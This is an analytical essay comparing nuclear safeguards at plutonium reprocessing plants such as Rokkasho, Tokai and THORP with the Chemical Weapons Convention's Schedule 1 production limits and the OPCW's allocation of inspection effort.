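In 1990, the physicist Marvin Miller calculated the smallest loss that accounting could reliably detect at Rokkasho. Miller used the IAEA's own formula, which Lyman reproduces:

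*E* = 3.29 × *σ* × *A*

Here *E* is the smallest detectable loss, *σ* is the relative uncertainty of the measurements, and *A* is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between two inventories.

The number 3.29 is the sum of two margins of 1.645. Inspectors want at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is missing, so they set the alarm level at 1.645 standard deviations above zero. They also want a 95% chance of detecting a real loss, which requires the loss to exceed the alarm level by another 1.645 standard deviations.

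With a 1% uncertainty and one inventory a year, Miller's answer was 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. (This implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium. At 8 tonnes, the answer would be 263 kg.) The same assumptions give the chance of an alarm for smaller losses:

| Plutonium missing after a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
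| 80 kg | 10 | 28% |
| 123 kg | 15 | 50% |
| 246 kg | 31 | 95% |

Losing enough plutonium for a bomb hardly changes the chance of an alarm. The plant would have to cut its overall error from 1% to about 0.03% to detect a loss of 8 kg with 95% confidence. Johnson acknowledged in 2006 that even an error of 0.7% to 0.8% at Rokkasho would leave the system far from the goal of detecting the loss of one significant quantity.

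The IAEA knew it could not meet the goal through accounting. For a time it used a looser standard, the "accountancy verification goal", which reflected what instruments could detect at a given plant. The agency left the term out of its revised criteria in 1991. Some saw the change as a move towards stricter accounting, but Lyman suggests it could also have been a way to hide how poorly accounting performed.

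### The inspection system at Rokkasho

The Rokkasho plant is in Aomori, in the north of Japan's main island. In 2005, Lyman described it as the only large commercial reprocessing plant under IAEA safeguards and called those safeguards the state of the art. An international team started work on the safeguards in the early 1990s, while the plant was still being designed.

Inspectors began by checking the pipes and tanks against the drawings during construction. This check matters even more than at an enrichment plant, because radiation makes many of the rooms inaccessible once spent fuel has passed through them. The IAEA Bulletin (1990) had warned that automation and remote handling, which protect workers from radiation, may also make the material harder for inspectors to reach.

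Inspectors are supposed to be there continuously while the plant is running, and they also use instruments and seals. Sensors in the tanks track the level, density and temperature of the liquid, so inspectors can compare what leaves one tank with what arrives in the next. Cameras can watch spent fuel on its way from the storage pool to the chopping machines, and seals can show whether anyone has drawn plutonium solution from a tank.

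Inspectors also take samples to a laboratory at the site, so they don't have to wait for radioactive samples to be shipped abroad. But the IAEA shares this laboratory with the operator. Lyman considers this a questionable compromise for the sake of cost and convenience, because the operator could tamper with samples.

These measurements allow near-real-time accounting, in which inspectors calculate a balance every week or so instead of once a year. Less plutonium passes through in a shorter period, so the error is smaller. At Miller's throughput, about 144 kg would pass through in a week, and the formula gives a smallest detectable loss of about 5 kg. Miller concluded that weekly inventories could detect the sudden loss of 8 kg.

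However, a full inventory takes about a week, so a plant could not hold one every week and still process fuel. Staff have to estimate the plutonium inside the equipment while the plant is running, which adds another error. Kuperman and colleagues cite an uncertainty of 6% for one of Rokkasho's monitoring systems, which measures fairly pure mixtures of plutonium and uranium. If the equipment held 130 kg of plutonium, a 6% error would be about 8 kg, or one significant quantity.

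Near-real-time accounting is also better at detecting sudden losses than slow ones. An operator who took 150 g a week would have about 8 kg after a year, yet each weekly balance would look normal. Inspectors would have to notice a slight trend over many weeks, and a gauge with a small constant error could produce the same trend.

The system also depends on the host government's cooperation, and a government that wanted a bomb would cooperate less. The team that developed the system wrote that the most important factor in its success was "open and full cooperation" between the IAEA, the state and the operator. Japan has sometimes blocked intrusive measures because it wanted to protect commercial secrets, according to Kuperman and colleagues, though the IAEA has never accused it of doing so to divert plutonium.

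### A plant that has not opened

The system has not yet been through a year of commercial operation. Construction at Rokkasho started in 1993 and was due to finish in 1997. *Rokkasho redux* (Suzuki, 2023) dates the tests with real spent fuel to 2006–2008, when the operator had trouble treating the liquid waste. Stricter safety rules followed the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2024) reports that the operator announced its 27th delay in August 2024, partly because it still had to complete a review of the ground model used in the plant's earthquake-resistant design.

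The official deadline is now the end of March 2027. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) reports that the governor of Aomori has said the plant will definitely miss it, while the national government has said the deadline still stands. In June 2026, the operator finished explaining its design to the safety regulator, more than six months late. Saitama Shimbun's *再処理審査で原燃説明終了* (2026) reports that the operator expected to need another three or four months to prepare an amended application. The review had no scheduled end date.

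The hardest accounting would come several years after the plant opens, once output has risen. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) reports that the operator plans to separate its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium between October 2027 and March 2028 and to reach 3.2 tonnes a year in fiscal year 2030. A 1% error would be 6 kg in the first period, which is less than a significant quantity, but 32 kg a year at the higher rate.

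### Tokai: 25 years of small differences

Japan's older reprocessing plant, at Tokai, started up in 1977. In January 2003, Japan admitted that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the spent fuel should have contained. That was about 25 significant quantities, and nearly 3% of the plutonium the plant was thought to have processed.

A few months later, Japan reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kg. It attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to plutonium left in the hulls. Lyman questioned how Japan could know these figures so precisely, since plutonium in waste and hulls is hard to measure and the original amount in the spent fuel was an estimate.

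Spread evenly over 25 years, a 206 kg shortfall is about 8 kg, or one significant quantity, a year, so it could have built up without any single year looking unusual. The revised figure of 59 kg was still more than seven significant quantities, even though it was less than 1% of the plutonium processed and so within the normal range of error. These figures are not evidence that Japan diverted any plutonium, but accounting alone could not have ruled out diversion, and the public explanation came decades after some of the plutonium had passed through the plant.

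A gap in the plutonium accounts at another Tokai plant took years to resolve, even though it probably had an innocent cause. The plant made fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides. Soon after it started up in 1988, staff noticed powder collecting in the gloveboxes, and 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994. Instruments could measure the trapped powder only to within about 15%, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. It asked the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, and the operator resisted.

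The Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, made the dispute public in 1994. The operator then shut the plant, recovered the powder and replaced old gloveboxes, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996, it announced that the unexplained amount was below 10 kg, though still more than one significant quantity. The inspectors had known about the problem but could not get the operator to act quickly.

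### THORP: a leak that went undetected for nine months

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) was part of the Sellafield nuclear site in north-west England. In February 2005, an audit of Sellafield found 29.6 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. The operator, British Nuclear Fuels, said that this did not mean any material had left its plants, and that THORP's systems for estimating plutonium were "the most advanced in the world".

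At that time, a pipe at THORP had already been leaking for months. It fed one of the plant's two accountancy tanks, and about 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel escaped, containing an estimated 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium (almost 24 significant quantities). In March 2005, about eight months after the leak began, the company's safeguards staff noticed an unusual difference between the plutonium expected in the spent fuel and the amount measured at the plant. Staff confirmed the leak a month later, and the public learned of it on 9 May.

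Accounting found the problem before the safety detectors did, as several of them were not working. But it took eight months, and the goal was to detect the loss of just 8 kg within one month. Inspectors from Euratom, the European inspectorate, had the same goal and access to the operator's data, but Lyman found no sign that they noticed sooner.

The delay also cast doubt on earlier claims about the plant. In 2001, British Nuclear Fuels and Euratom staff had written that near-real-time accounting was "fully operational" at THORP. After the leak, the company said its accounting system was for overall balances and was not designed to track material in real time.

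A leak is an imperfect test of safeguards. The liquid collected inside the building, so there was no removal for the cameras and seals to detect. But nobody was trying to hide the loss. A state diverting plutonium could have taken much less than 190 kg and falsified the measurements to match.

### The dispute over timely detection

Lyman concludes that safeguards at large reprocessing plants cannot come close to meeting the IAEA's own detection goals, as do Kuperman and colleagues. Cochran considers the one-month detection goal too long in any case. He thinks a small shielded workshop could turn a plutonium compound into enough metal for a few bombs in a few days.

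Kuperman and colleagues want governments to stop building or expanding such plants, at least in countries that might seek weapons, until safeguards can meet the goals. Lyman adds that small losses matter more if the buyer is a terrorist group, because the group might need only one or two bombs and would not respond to diplomatic pressure.

Defenders of the system reply that inspectors do not rely on accounting alone. J. E. Lovett made the opposing case in a symposium paper, "International Safeguards for Reprocessing Can be Effective" (American Physical Society, 1990). Johnson accepted the 80 kg figure and wrote that this was why the IAEA needed additional measures, many of which inspectors could carry out on short-notice random visits.

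Inspectors supplement material accounting mainly with containment and surveillance. To steal plutonium, someone has to move it through a wall, a door or a valve. If inspectors know every route out and cover each one with a camera, a seal or a radiation detector, they can have some confidence that the plutonium is still inside without knowing exactly how much there is. On this view, an accounting gap is a reason to investigate rather than a sign that enough plutonium for a bomb is missing.

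The IAEA also looks at the country as a whole, because a state that diverted plutonium would still need somewhere to make it into a weapon. If the agency has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities, it may reduce some of its accounting checks there. By 2010, it was applying this approach in 47 states.

The critics find gaps in both replies. Cameras and seals cannot cover many parts of a reprocessing plant because of its many pipes, pumps, valves and tanks. Kuperman and colleagues also reported in 2014 that the extra measures Johnson had called for were not yet in place. The whole-country approach depends on inspectors finding every secret workshop and on the state not sending its plutonium abroad for processing.

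Containment works well against simple theft through a known exit, but it depends on inspectors having found every exit before radiation made the building inaccessible, and on the equipment working without a break. Inspectors can reweigh a uranium cylinder if its seal fails, but if a camera fails at a large reprocessing plant, they can only go back to the material balance, and its error may be many times larger than the amount they are looking for.

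## What may a state make at a Schedule 1 facility, and how is it checked?

At a large reprocessing plant, a 1% measurement error can hide enough plutonium for several bombs. The Chemical Weapons Convention largely avoids this problem by keeping the most dangerous sites it covers small. Parties may not run nerve agent factories, but they may make limited amounts of the agents for purposes such as testing gas masks, detectors and antidotes.

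The rules are in Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site publishes as the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

### The 1-tonne limit

A state may make, acquire, keep, use or transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. "Protective" means directly related to defence against chemical weapons. The purpose must also justify the amount, so a state that needs 2 kg a year to test its masks may not make 500 kg.

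A state may hold no more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time. It may also acquire no more than 1 tonne in any year, whether it makes the chemicals, imports them or takes them from old weapons stocks. A state with 900 kg in store could add only 100 kg until it used some up, and a state that emptied its store every month could still acquire only 1 tonne over the year.

Both limits apply to a country's total across all its sites. A tonne could still kill a great many people, but it is tiny compared with the 70,000 tonnes of declared weapons that states have destroyed. States seem to need much less than a tonne each. The OPCW reports that by July 2023, the states that were destroying their stockpiles had kept a combined total of only 2.9 tonnes of Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes.

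A state may send these chemicals only to another party, which may not pass them on to a third country. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days in advance. The only exception is for transfers of 5 mg or less of saxitoxin, a toxin used in medical testing. The governments need only notify the OPCW of these by the time of the transfer.

Because states trade so little in Schedule 1 chemicals, their declarations match much more often than those for less dangerous chemicals. States declared 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals for 2023, and both the sending and receiving governments had reported 28 of them. By contrast, about 70% of the larger transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals showed discrepancies.

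### More than one site

A common belief is that each state may make Schedule 1 chemicals at only one site. The treaty does require a "single small-scale facility" for most production, but it also allows three kinds of exception:

| Type of site | Permitted purposes | Limit on production | Number allowed per state | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | All four | Within the national limit of 1 tonne | One | Yes |
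| Other protective facility | Protective | 10 kg a year | One | Yes |
| Other research, medical or pharmaceutical facility | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year each | No fixed number | Yes |
| Small laboratory | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g a year each | No fixed number | No |

At the end of 2024, 24 states had 28 declared facilities between them, so at least four facilities must have been in the second or third category. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 24 states that submitted production forecasts for 2026. They include the United States, China, India, Pakistan, Iran, Singapore, Slovakia and Switzerland, but not Russia or Germany.

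The exemption for small laboratories leaves a gap in the OPCW's information. A country with 50 laboratories, each making 99 g a year, could legally produce almost 5 kg without declaring any of it. That production still counts towards the country's 1-tonne limit, but the OPCW has to trust the government to add it up.

Britain requires a licence to work with Schedule 1 chemicals, except for some limited uses, and licence holders report their production and use to the government every year. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) counts 11 organisations licensed for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, two of which had permission to make the chemicals. Britain has declared only one Schedule 1 organisation a year since 2010, so both probably make less than 100 g.

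### Where the tonne and the single site came from

The idea of a ceiling goes back at least to US-Soviet talks in the late 1970s. The Soviet side agreed in principle to limit "super-toxic" chemicals for protective purposes, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*.

In a paper for the disarmament negotiations in Geneva, the United States (1983) proposed a limit of one metric ton. Each state would have to make the chemicals at "a single specialized facility" with limited capacity and regular international inspections. The Soviet Union also wanted a one-ton limit and one facility, "in order to ensure the most effective monitoring", in the words of a 1984 pamphlet on the Marxists Internet Archive.

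The American one-ton limit covered only chemicals for protective purposes, while the Soviet limit also covered chemicals for industry, medicine and research. The final treaty is closer to the Soviet version, because medical and research chemicals count towards its limit.

Governments argued for longer about whether all production had to take place at one site. According to Bernauer's guide to the negotiations, *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), the United States wanted to allow laboratory quantities elsewhere because, it argued, a strict single-site rule would interfere with civilian industry, especially drug companies. The Soviet Union and its allies opposed this until 1987 or 1988, when they accepted an exception for nitrogen mustard, a chemical weapon that doctors also use against cancer. American and Soviet negotiators then agreed on rules for other sites making between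 100 g and 10 kg a year, and these rules went into the draft treaty in 1989.

Laboratories making less than 100 g were harder to agree on, partly because East and West organised research differently. Governments controlled this work in the Soviet bloc, but companies and universities did much of it in the West, where governments feared that inspectors would hinder it or expose commercial secrets. The Soviet Union wanted states to declare every laboratory but without routine inspections, while the United States thought international checks were unnecessary. Sweden wanted states to declare at least the laboratories that did protective work.

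In the final text, small laboratories are exempt from declaration and inspection, but they may not make Schedule 1 chemicals for protective purposes. The work most closely related to weapons therefore has to take place at sites that inspectors can visit. The negotiators also relaxed the limit on protective production outside the main site. In 1989, they had dropped the idea of allowing more than 100 g, but the treaty permits up to 10 kg at one other facility.

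Another American proposal would have limited each state to making 10 g a year of "ultra-toxic" chemicals, probably toxins such as ricin and saxitoxin. Part VI contains no such limit.

By June 1992, governments had basically agreed on Part VI, among other sections, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992). They were still arguing about ordinary chemical plants and some details of challenge inspections. They apparently found it easier to agree on strict rules for a few small sites with little commercial value than on looser rules for thousands of factories.

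### Why limit the size of the equipment?

Counting what a facility has made is not enough to enforce a limit, because inspectors cannot weigh chemicals that left before they arrived. A facility with large enough equipment could also obey the limit for years and then break it quickly. Bernauer reports that negotiators worried about plants that made little or none of a listed chemical but could make much more.

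They therefore wanted to limit capacity as well as output, but struggled to define it. In 1987, technical experts described capacity as the amount of a particular substance that a plant could make in a year with the process it used or planned to use. They also drafted a formula for calculating it. But the answer would change with the chemical and the process, so the same room could have several different capacities. At the end of 1989, governments still had not agreed on a general definition. (The capacity of a chip fab is ambiguous in a similar way, because it depends on which chips the fab makes and how many of them work.)

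The negotiators found a simpler solution for the single small-scale facility, which was to limit the volume of its reaction vessels (the containers in which the chemicals react) and how it could operate them. Delegations proposed limits of 1, 10 and 100 litres per vessel, and the treaty uses the largest. It also limits the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres to 500 litres.

Inspectors can check these limits just by finding the vessels and confirming their size, without knowing what the facility made last year. Hiding a 1,000-litre vessel is also harder than changing a number in a logbook.

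The facility also may not set up its production lines for continuous operation. In batch production, staff fill a vessel, wait for the reaction and empty it before starting again. A continuous line takes in ingredients and puts out product without stopping, so even a vessel small enough to meet the volume limits could make a large amount over a year.

Even together, the two rules do not guarantee that a state stays below 1 tonne. At the density of water, 500 litres of product weighs half a tonne, so vessels filled entirely with finished product would reach the limit after two loads. Real loads would contain less product, but a busy facility might still exceed a tonne within a year, so inspectors have to count the output too. The equipment limits are better at preventing production on a military scale, because making 100 tonnes would take at least 200 loads even if every load were entirely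 product.

The limits also have gaps. Vessels of 5 litres or less do not count towards the 500-litre total, however many there are, and the volume limits apply only to the single small-scale facility. In 1989, negotiators still planned for inspectors to check that the smaller facilities could not make more than 10 kg a year. The final text does not include that check, so the 10 kg limit depends on inspectors counting correctly.

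### Notice, forecasts and facility agreements

A state must declare a new single small-scale facility to the OPCW at least 180 days before it starts work, giving the facility's exact location, a detailed technical description, an equipment list and diagrams. A 10 kg facility needs a less detailed declaration, also at least 180 days ahead. The state must also give 180 days' notice of any change to either declaration. The OPCW has guidelines for confirming that a single small-scale facility has stopped work when a state wants to replace it.

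The state then reports on each facility twice a year. At least 90 days before the year begins, it forecasts which Schedule 1 chemicals the facility will make, how much and for what purpose. Within 90 days of the end of the year, it reports what the facility made, used, received, sent out and stored. This second report also covers any listed ingredients used in production and the largest quantity stored at any time.

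A forecast is a little like the daily "mailbox" declarations at enrichment plants, because the state commits itself before it knows what inspectors will find. But a year-long forecast is much less useful for catching brief misuse, because it would not show whether a particular batch made on a given day was legitimate.

Of the 24 states, 21 met the 2 October 2025 deadline for filing their 2026 forecasts. Britain sent its forecast in August. Belgium filed last, about five weeks after the deadline.

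The state must also negotiate a facility agreement with the OPCW for each declared Schedule 1 facility, setting out in detail how inspections will work there. A new facility may not start work until its agreement is in place. Negotiators began drafting a model agreement in the 1980s. According to Bernauer, a 1987 version covered the number and type of inspections, the instruments inspectors could use, samples, records and what to do if the facility closed temporarily.

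In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security regulates facilities outside the government. Under its rules, inspectors and their American hosts negotiate a draft agreement during an inspection, and the facility can comment before the government approves the final version. The agreement also determines how long inspections last, whereas other plants have fixed limits, such as 96 hours for Schedule 2 and 24 hours for Schedule 3.

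These agreements let both sides settle many questions about access in advance. They also protect the operator, because inspectors arrive knowing which procedures they have to follow.

Part VI allows the OPCW to monitor declared facilities with on-site instruments as well as visits. But the Bureau of Industry and Security does not expect instruments to be used this way at the facilities it regulates. If other countries take the same approach, nobody outside a facility continuously monitors it between inspections. Enrichment plants, by contrast, have moved towards monitors that work every day.

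### What happens during an inspection

The American rules give 72 hours' notice before a team arrives in the country for a first inspection and 24 hours for a routine one. Both are much longer than the two hours an enrichment plant gets before an unannounced visit to its centrifuge halls. That much notice might be enough to move a small container of chemicals, but probably not to remove a large piece of equipment without leaving signs.

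The OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016) show what an inspection team does on site. After the usual briefing and tour, the team and the operator agree on an inspection plan. The inspectors then record each room's main equipment and use, and mark on a building plan any changes since the last visit.

At a single small-scale facility, inspectors compare each piece of equipment with the declared list. At the first inspection, they must also confirm that the reaction vessels are within the treaty's limits.

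Next, the inspectors check the stored chemicals. They may check every container or only some, but if they check only some, they must explain how they chose them. They weigh each chosen container, subtract its empty weight, and compare the result with the facility's records. Inspectors can weigh these chemicals because they are in containers, unlike the plutonium in a reprocessing plant's pipes.

They also reconstruct the facility's accounts for the previous three years and the current year so far. Suppose a facility began a year with 2,000 g of a chemical, made 500 g, sent 100 g to another site and used 700 g in experiments. It should have 1,700 g left. If the inspectors find that amount and the earlier records agree, the figures are consistent.

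They can still be false, because the 700 g no longer exists and the inspectors have to rely mainly on laboratory records for it. If staff used only 300 g, took the other 400 g away and recorded all 700 g as used, the balance would look the same. It also would not show a secret batch that staff made and removed before the visit, much as an enrichment plant's accounts can omit uranium that the operator never declared.

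For this reason, inspectors also check the ingredients. The OPCW's template includes a table that compares declared and verified amounts of listed ingredients over several years. If too much of an ingredient has disappeared, the facility may have made an unreported batch. Samples can also help, but under the American rules inspectors may use them only to look for undeclared listed chemicals, unless the two sides agree otherwise.

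At a single small-scale facility, inspectors must confirm that the declared quantities are correct and that the total does not exceed 1 tonne. At a 10 kg facility, they must also confirm that the facility makes only the Schedule 1 chemicals it has declared, that the amounts suit the stated purpose and that nobody has diverted any.

The inspection team records any problem as an "issue requiring further attention" or an "uncertainty". The state can add comments to the report, and an inspector who disagrees with the rest of the team can record the disagreement in it. Of the OPCW's 200 industrial inspections in 2024, 11 led to issues requiring further attention, and none led to an uncertainty.

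The public learns little about individual visits, because the reports can be confidential. Britain's single small-scale facility is at Porton Down, a government defence laboratory. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reports that OPCW inspectors visited it in 2025, as they have every two years since 2013. It says they left no issues unresolved and praised the cooperation. Its account omits the amounts in store and the results of the weighing.

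### The first additions to the list

These checks cover only the chemicals on Schedule 1, and for more than 20 years the treaty's members added none. In November 2019, they agreed to two sets of additions, one proposed by Canada, the Netherlands and the United States, and the other by Russia. The additions included Novichok nerve agents, one of which attackers had used in Salisbury, England, in 2018.

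It was already illegal to make Novichok agents as weapons. But until the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, a defence laboratory could make 1 kg to test masks without declaring it under the Schedule 1 rules. After that date, the same 1 kg counted towards the 1-tonne limit and had to be made at a declared facility. Governments also had to notify the OPCW before sending any of the newly listed chemicals abroad.

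The convention did not explain how declarations should work when the list changed. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) addressed this by distinguishing between facilities that states had already declared and those they had not, and between existing and planned work.

If an undeclared facility was already making the new chemicals and was due to continue in 2021, the state had to declare it by 2 October 2020. The state then had to conclude a facility agreement as soon as possible, and the facility would receive a first inspection. A facility that had not yet started had to follow the usual rules, including 180 days' notice. Declared facilities could continue work already under way without a 180-day pause, even if the state needed to update its original declaration.

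The first reports on past production covered only the period from 7 June to 31 December 2020 and were due by 31 March 2021. If inspectors found unreported work with the new chemicals before that deadline, they would only note it for future monitoring. If they found it afterwards, they would record an issue requiring further attention and keep the case open until the state declared the work.

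## Did having few sites make inspection more intense, and what did it cost?

A regime that covers few sites is supposed to let inspectors spend longer at each one. The OPCW publishes how many inspector-days it spends on each class of chemical site, which allows a fairly direct test of this.

### How the OPCW divides its time

In 2024, OPCW teams spent 2,223 inspector-days on 200 visits to industrial sites, a category that includes the Schedule 1 facilities. The counts below come from the OPCW's report on that year, and the figures in the last two columns come from dividing those counts.

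| Class | Sites open to inspection | Sites inspected | Inspector-days | Days per visit | Days per site open to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 (39%) | 229 | 20.8 | 8.2 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 (18%) | 755 | 18.0 | 3.3 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 (3%) | 98 | 9.8 | 0.26 |
| Other chemical production facilities | 4,441 | 137 (3%) | 1,141 | 8.3 | 0.26 |
| All | 5,072 | 200 (4%) | 2,223 | 11.1 | 0.44 |

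The OPCW spent an average of 8.2 inspector-days on each Schedule 1 facility on its list (229 ÷ 28) and 0.26 on each ordinary chemical plant (1,141 ÷ 4,441). Schedule 1 facilities got about 32 times as much inspection time per site.

Most of that gap comes from how often inspectors visit. A Schedule 1 facility was about 13 times as likely as an ordinary plant to get a visit in 2024, and the visit used 2.5 times as many inspector-days. A Schedule 1 visit takes only slightly more effort than a Schedule 2 visit (21 inspector-days against 18). At the 2024 rates, inspectors would visit a Schedule 1 facility every two and a half years on average, a Schedule 2 site every five and a half years, and an ordinary plant every 32 years.

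The OPCW still spends most of its inspection time outside Schedule 1 facilities. The 28 Schedule 1 facilities took 10% of the industrial inspector-days, while ordinary plants took 51%. If the OPCW had spent all its industrial inspector-days on Schedule 1, each facility could have had 79 instead of eight. Non-routine missions took another 820 inspector-days, more than three times the Schedule 1 total, in a year when OPCW teams were examining alleged uses of toxic chemicals in Syria and Ukraine.

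### Few sites or dangerous sites?

Schedule 1 facilities are both the rarest and the most dangerous sites on the list, so either rarity or danger could explain their high figure. The other classes help to separate these two explanations.

There are 12 times as many ordinary plants as Schedule 3 plants, yet sites in both classes got 0.26 inspector-days each, so being in a smaller class did not bring Schedule 3 plants more inspection. Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 are broadly similar in size (229 and 374 sites), but a Schedule 2 site got almost 13 times as many inspector-days as a Schedule 3 site. The main difference between those two classes is that Schedule 2 chemicals are more dangerous, so negotiators wrote stricter rules for them.

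Four classes are too few for a proper statistical test, but the inspection rules support the same conclusion. According to the OPCW's 2014 fact sheet, the organisation decides how often to visit Schedule 2 sites based on the risk at each one. It picks Schedule 3 and ordinary plants largely at random, while trying to spread visits fairly between countries.

The treaty also caps visits to these two lower classes. In any one country, the OPCW may make at most 20 visits a year, or three plus 5% of the number of such sites there, whichever is lower. A country with 200 of these plants can get at most 13 visits a year. A country with 1,000 can get at most 20, or 2% of its plants, however many inspectors the OPCW hires.

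The OPCW seems to concentrate on Schedule 1 facilities because of the hazard, and it can do so because there are few of them. Giving every ordinary plant 8.2 inspector-days a year would take about 36,000 inspector-days, or 16 times the OPCW's whole industrial effort in 2024. If the OPCW instead moved the 229 inspector-days it spends on Schedule 1 to the ordinary plants, each plant would gain about 25 minutes of one inspector's time a year.

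### Fewer visits than planned

The OPCW once expected to visit the most dangerous sites much more often. Its 2014 fact sheet gives an average of two inspections a year for a single small-scale facility and one a year for other Schedule 1 facilities.

Each state may have only one single small-scale facility, so at most 24 of the 28 facilities declared at the end of 2024 can belong to that type. At the 2014 rates of two visits to each single small-scale facility and one to each other facility, the 28 facilities would have received up to 52 visits. The OPCW made 11, fewer than one per facility.

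The higher rate may never have been normal practice. Inspectors have visited Britain's facility at Porton Down only once every two years since 2013, so its rate was already well below the published average when the fact sheet came out. Fifty-two visits as long as those in 2024 would take about 1,080 inspector-days, nearly half of the industrial total. The short list of sites made very intense inspection possible, but the OPCW has inspected them less than it could.

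There is a reasonable case for the lower rate. If a small laboratory's reaction vessels and purposes have not changed, inspectors would find little new every six months, and they review several years of accounts when they visit anyway. But if visits follow a steady two-year rhythm, a government that wants to misuse its facility can guess when inspectors will be away. Fixed monthly visits to an enrichment plant have the same weakness.

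The total number of industrial inspections has also fallen. The OPCW made 241 a year from 2015 to 2019. The pandemic cut the figure to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, and it then rose to 160 in 2022, 196 in 2023 and 200 in 2024. If the OPCW had kept making 241 a year, it would have made 487 more inspections from 2020 to 2024, or about two years' worth.

Chemical analysis became rarer too. Inspectors took and analysed samples on 11 industrial inspections in 2015, on none in 2021 or 2022, and on six in 2024. Inspector-days do not capture this change, because a team's four days of reading logbooks count the same as four days of testing residues.

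To reduce travel, the OPCW often sends a team to more than one site on the same trip. It made 54 of these sequential missions in 2024, close to the 60 in 2019.

### The dispute over 210 or 241 inspections

The OPCW (2025) approved a budget for 210 industrial inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. India had wanted 241 in both years.

India argued in *Administrative and Financial Matters*, a statement to the OPCW's executive council, that the higher number, 241, would fit within "zero nominal growth", a budget that does not rise in cash terms. It added in *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* that members should not see 241 as an increase, because it only restored the pre-pandemic level. India suggested that if money ran short in 2027, the OPCW could use funds left over from 2024 and cut administrative spending.

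India has the history right, but the extra inspections would make little difference at ordinary plants. If the OPCW divided its visits as it did in 2024, an ordinary plant could expect one about every 31 years with 210 inspections and every 27 years with 241. Few plant managers would behave differently because of that. If the same 31 visits all went to Schedule 1 facilities, they would raise the 2024 figure from 11 to 42, or one and a half visits per facility every year. (They would also take more than twice as many inspector-days as visits to ordinary plants.)

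A 15% increase in inspections could completely change a regime with 28 sites but adds very little to one with thousands. But the OPCW's members also value equal treatment and broad coverage. If inspectors visited almost nothing except defence laboratories, ordinary plants, some of which could be converted to make weapons, would go almost uninspected.

### How the IAEA divides its time

IAEA inspectors carried out more than 3,000 field activities in 2024 at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and smaller locations, an average of a little over two per site, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

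Few of the sites under IAEA safeguards can make weapons material. *The Annual Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020) lists all of them, roughly 700 in total. Of these, 19 are enrichment plants and 11 are reprocessing plants, together about 4% of the list. About 250 entries are for power reactors. Fewer than 30 of the sites are large working enrichment or reprocessing plants, because the count includes several small laboratories and some plants that states were still planning or had begun to dismantle. Argentina's three enrichment sites, for example, include a mock-up laboratory and a pilot plant.

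The list is short partly because it omits many of the plants that matter most. Russia and the United States each had one storage site on it and no enrichment plant, because safeguards in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states cover only selected facilities. India had reactors, fuel factories and storage sites on the list, but no enrichment or reprocessing plant. Pakistan had only reactors. Whether the IAEA covers a sensitive plant therefore depends on the country's legal status as well as the plant's danger.

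The IAEA spends far more time at the enrichment plants it inspects than at an average site. The annual inventory at a large plant can take ten inspectors five days, or 50 inspector-days. If each of the other 11 monthly visits takes two inspectors two days, that adds 44 inspector-days, for a total of nearly 100 a year. This is about 12 times the OPCW's average for a Schedule 1 facility.

A large reprocessing plant with inspectors always present needs at least 3 × 365 = 1,095 inspector-days a year, because keeping even one inspector on duty day and night takes three shifts. That is almost five times as many as the OPCW used for all its Schedule 1 facilities in 2024.

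The amount of material passing through each facility is a better explanation for such a large difference than the length of the lists, since both lists are short. A Schedule 1 facility makes small batches, while a plant like Rokkasho would separate hundreds of significant quantities of plutonium a year. Inspectors have to be at such a plant often because so much material can go missing between visits.

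### Integrated safeguards

The IAEA also does less at ordinary sites in countries where it is confident that no secret nuclear activity exists. Under this approach, called integrated safeguards, it combines its traditional inspections with the wider information and access that an additional protocol provides, and cuts the inspections that have become less useful.

Spent reactor fuel is the clearest example. If the IAEA has good reason to think a state has no hidden reprocessing plant, missing spent fuel is less urgent, so the agency can extend its detection goal from three months to a year. A reactor that needed four checks a year may then need one, plus some chance of a random visit.

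This raises the sensitive plants' share of inspection work even if inspectors do nothing more there. Suppose a country has 20 reactors and one large enrichment plant that needs 100 inspector-days a year. If each reactor gets four visits a year of two inspector-days each, the reactors take 160 inspector-days and the enrichment plant accounts for 38% of the total. If each reactor gets only one visit, the reactors take 40 and the enrichment plant's share rises to 71%. Random visits to the reactors would use up some of the days saved, and the IAEA may also reduce its work at the enrichment plant by replacing monthly visits with fewer unannounced ones.

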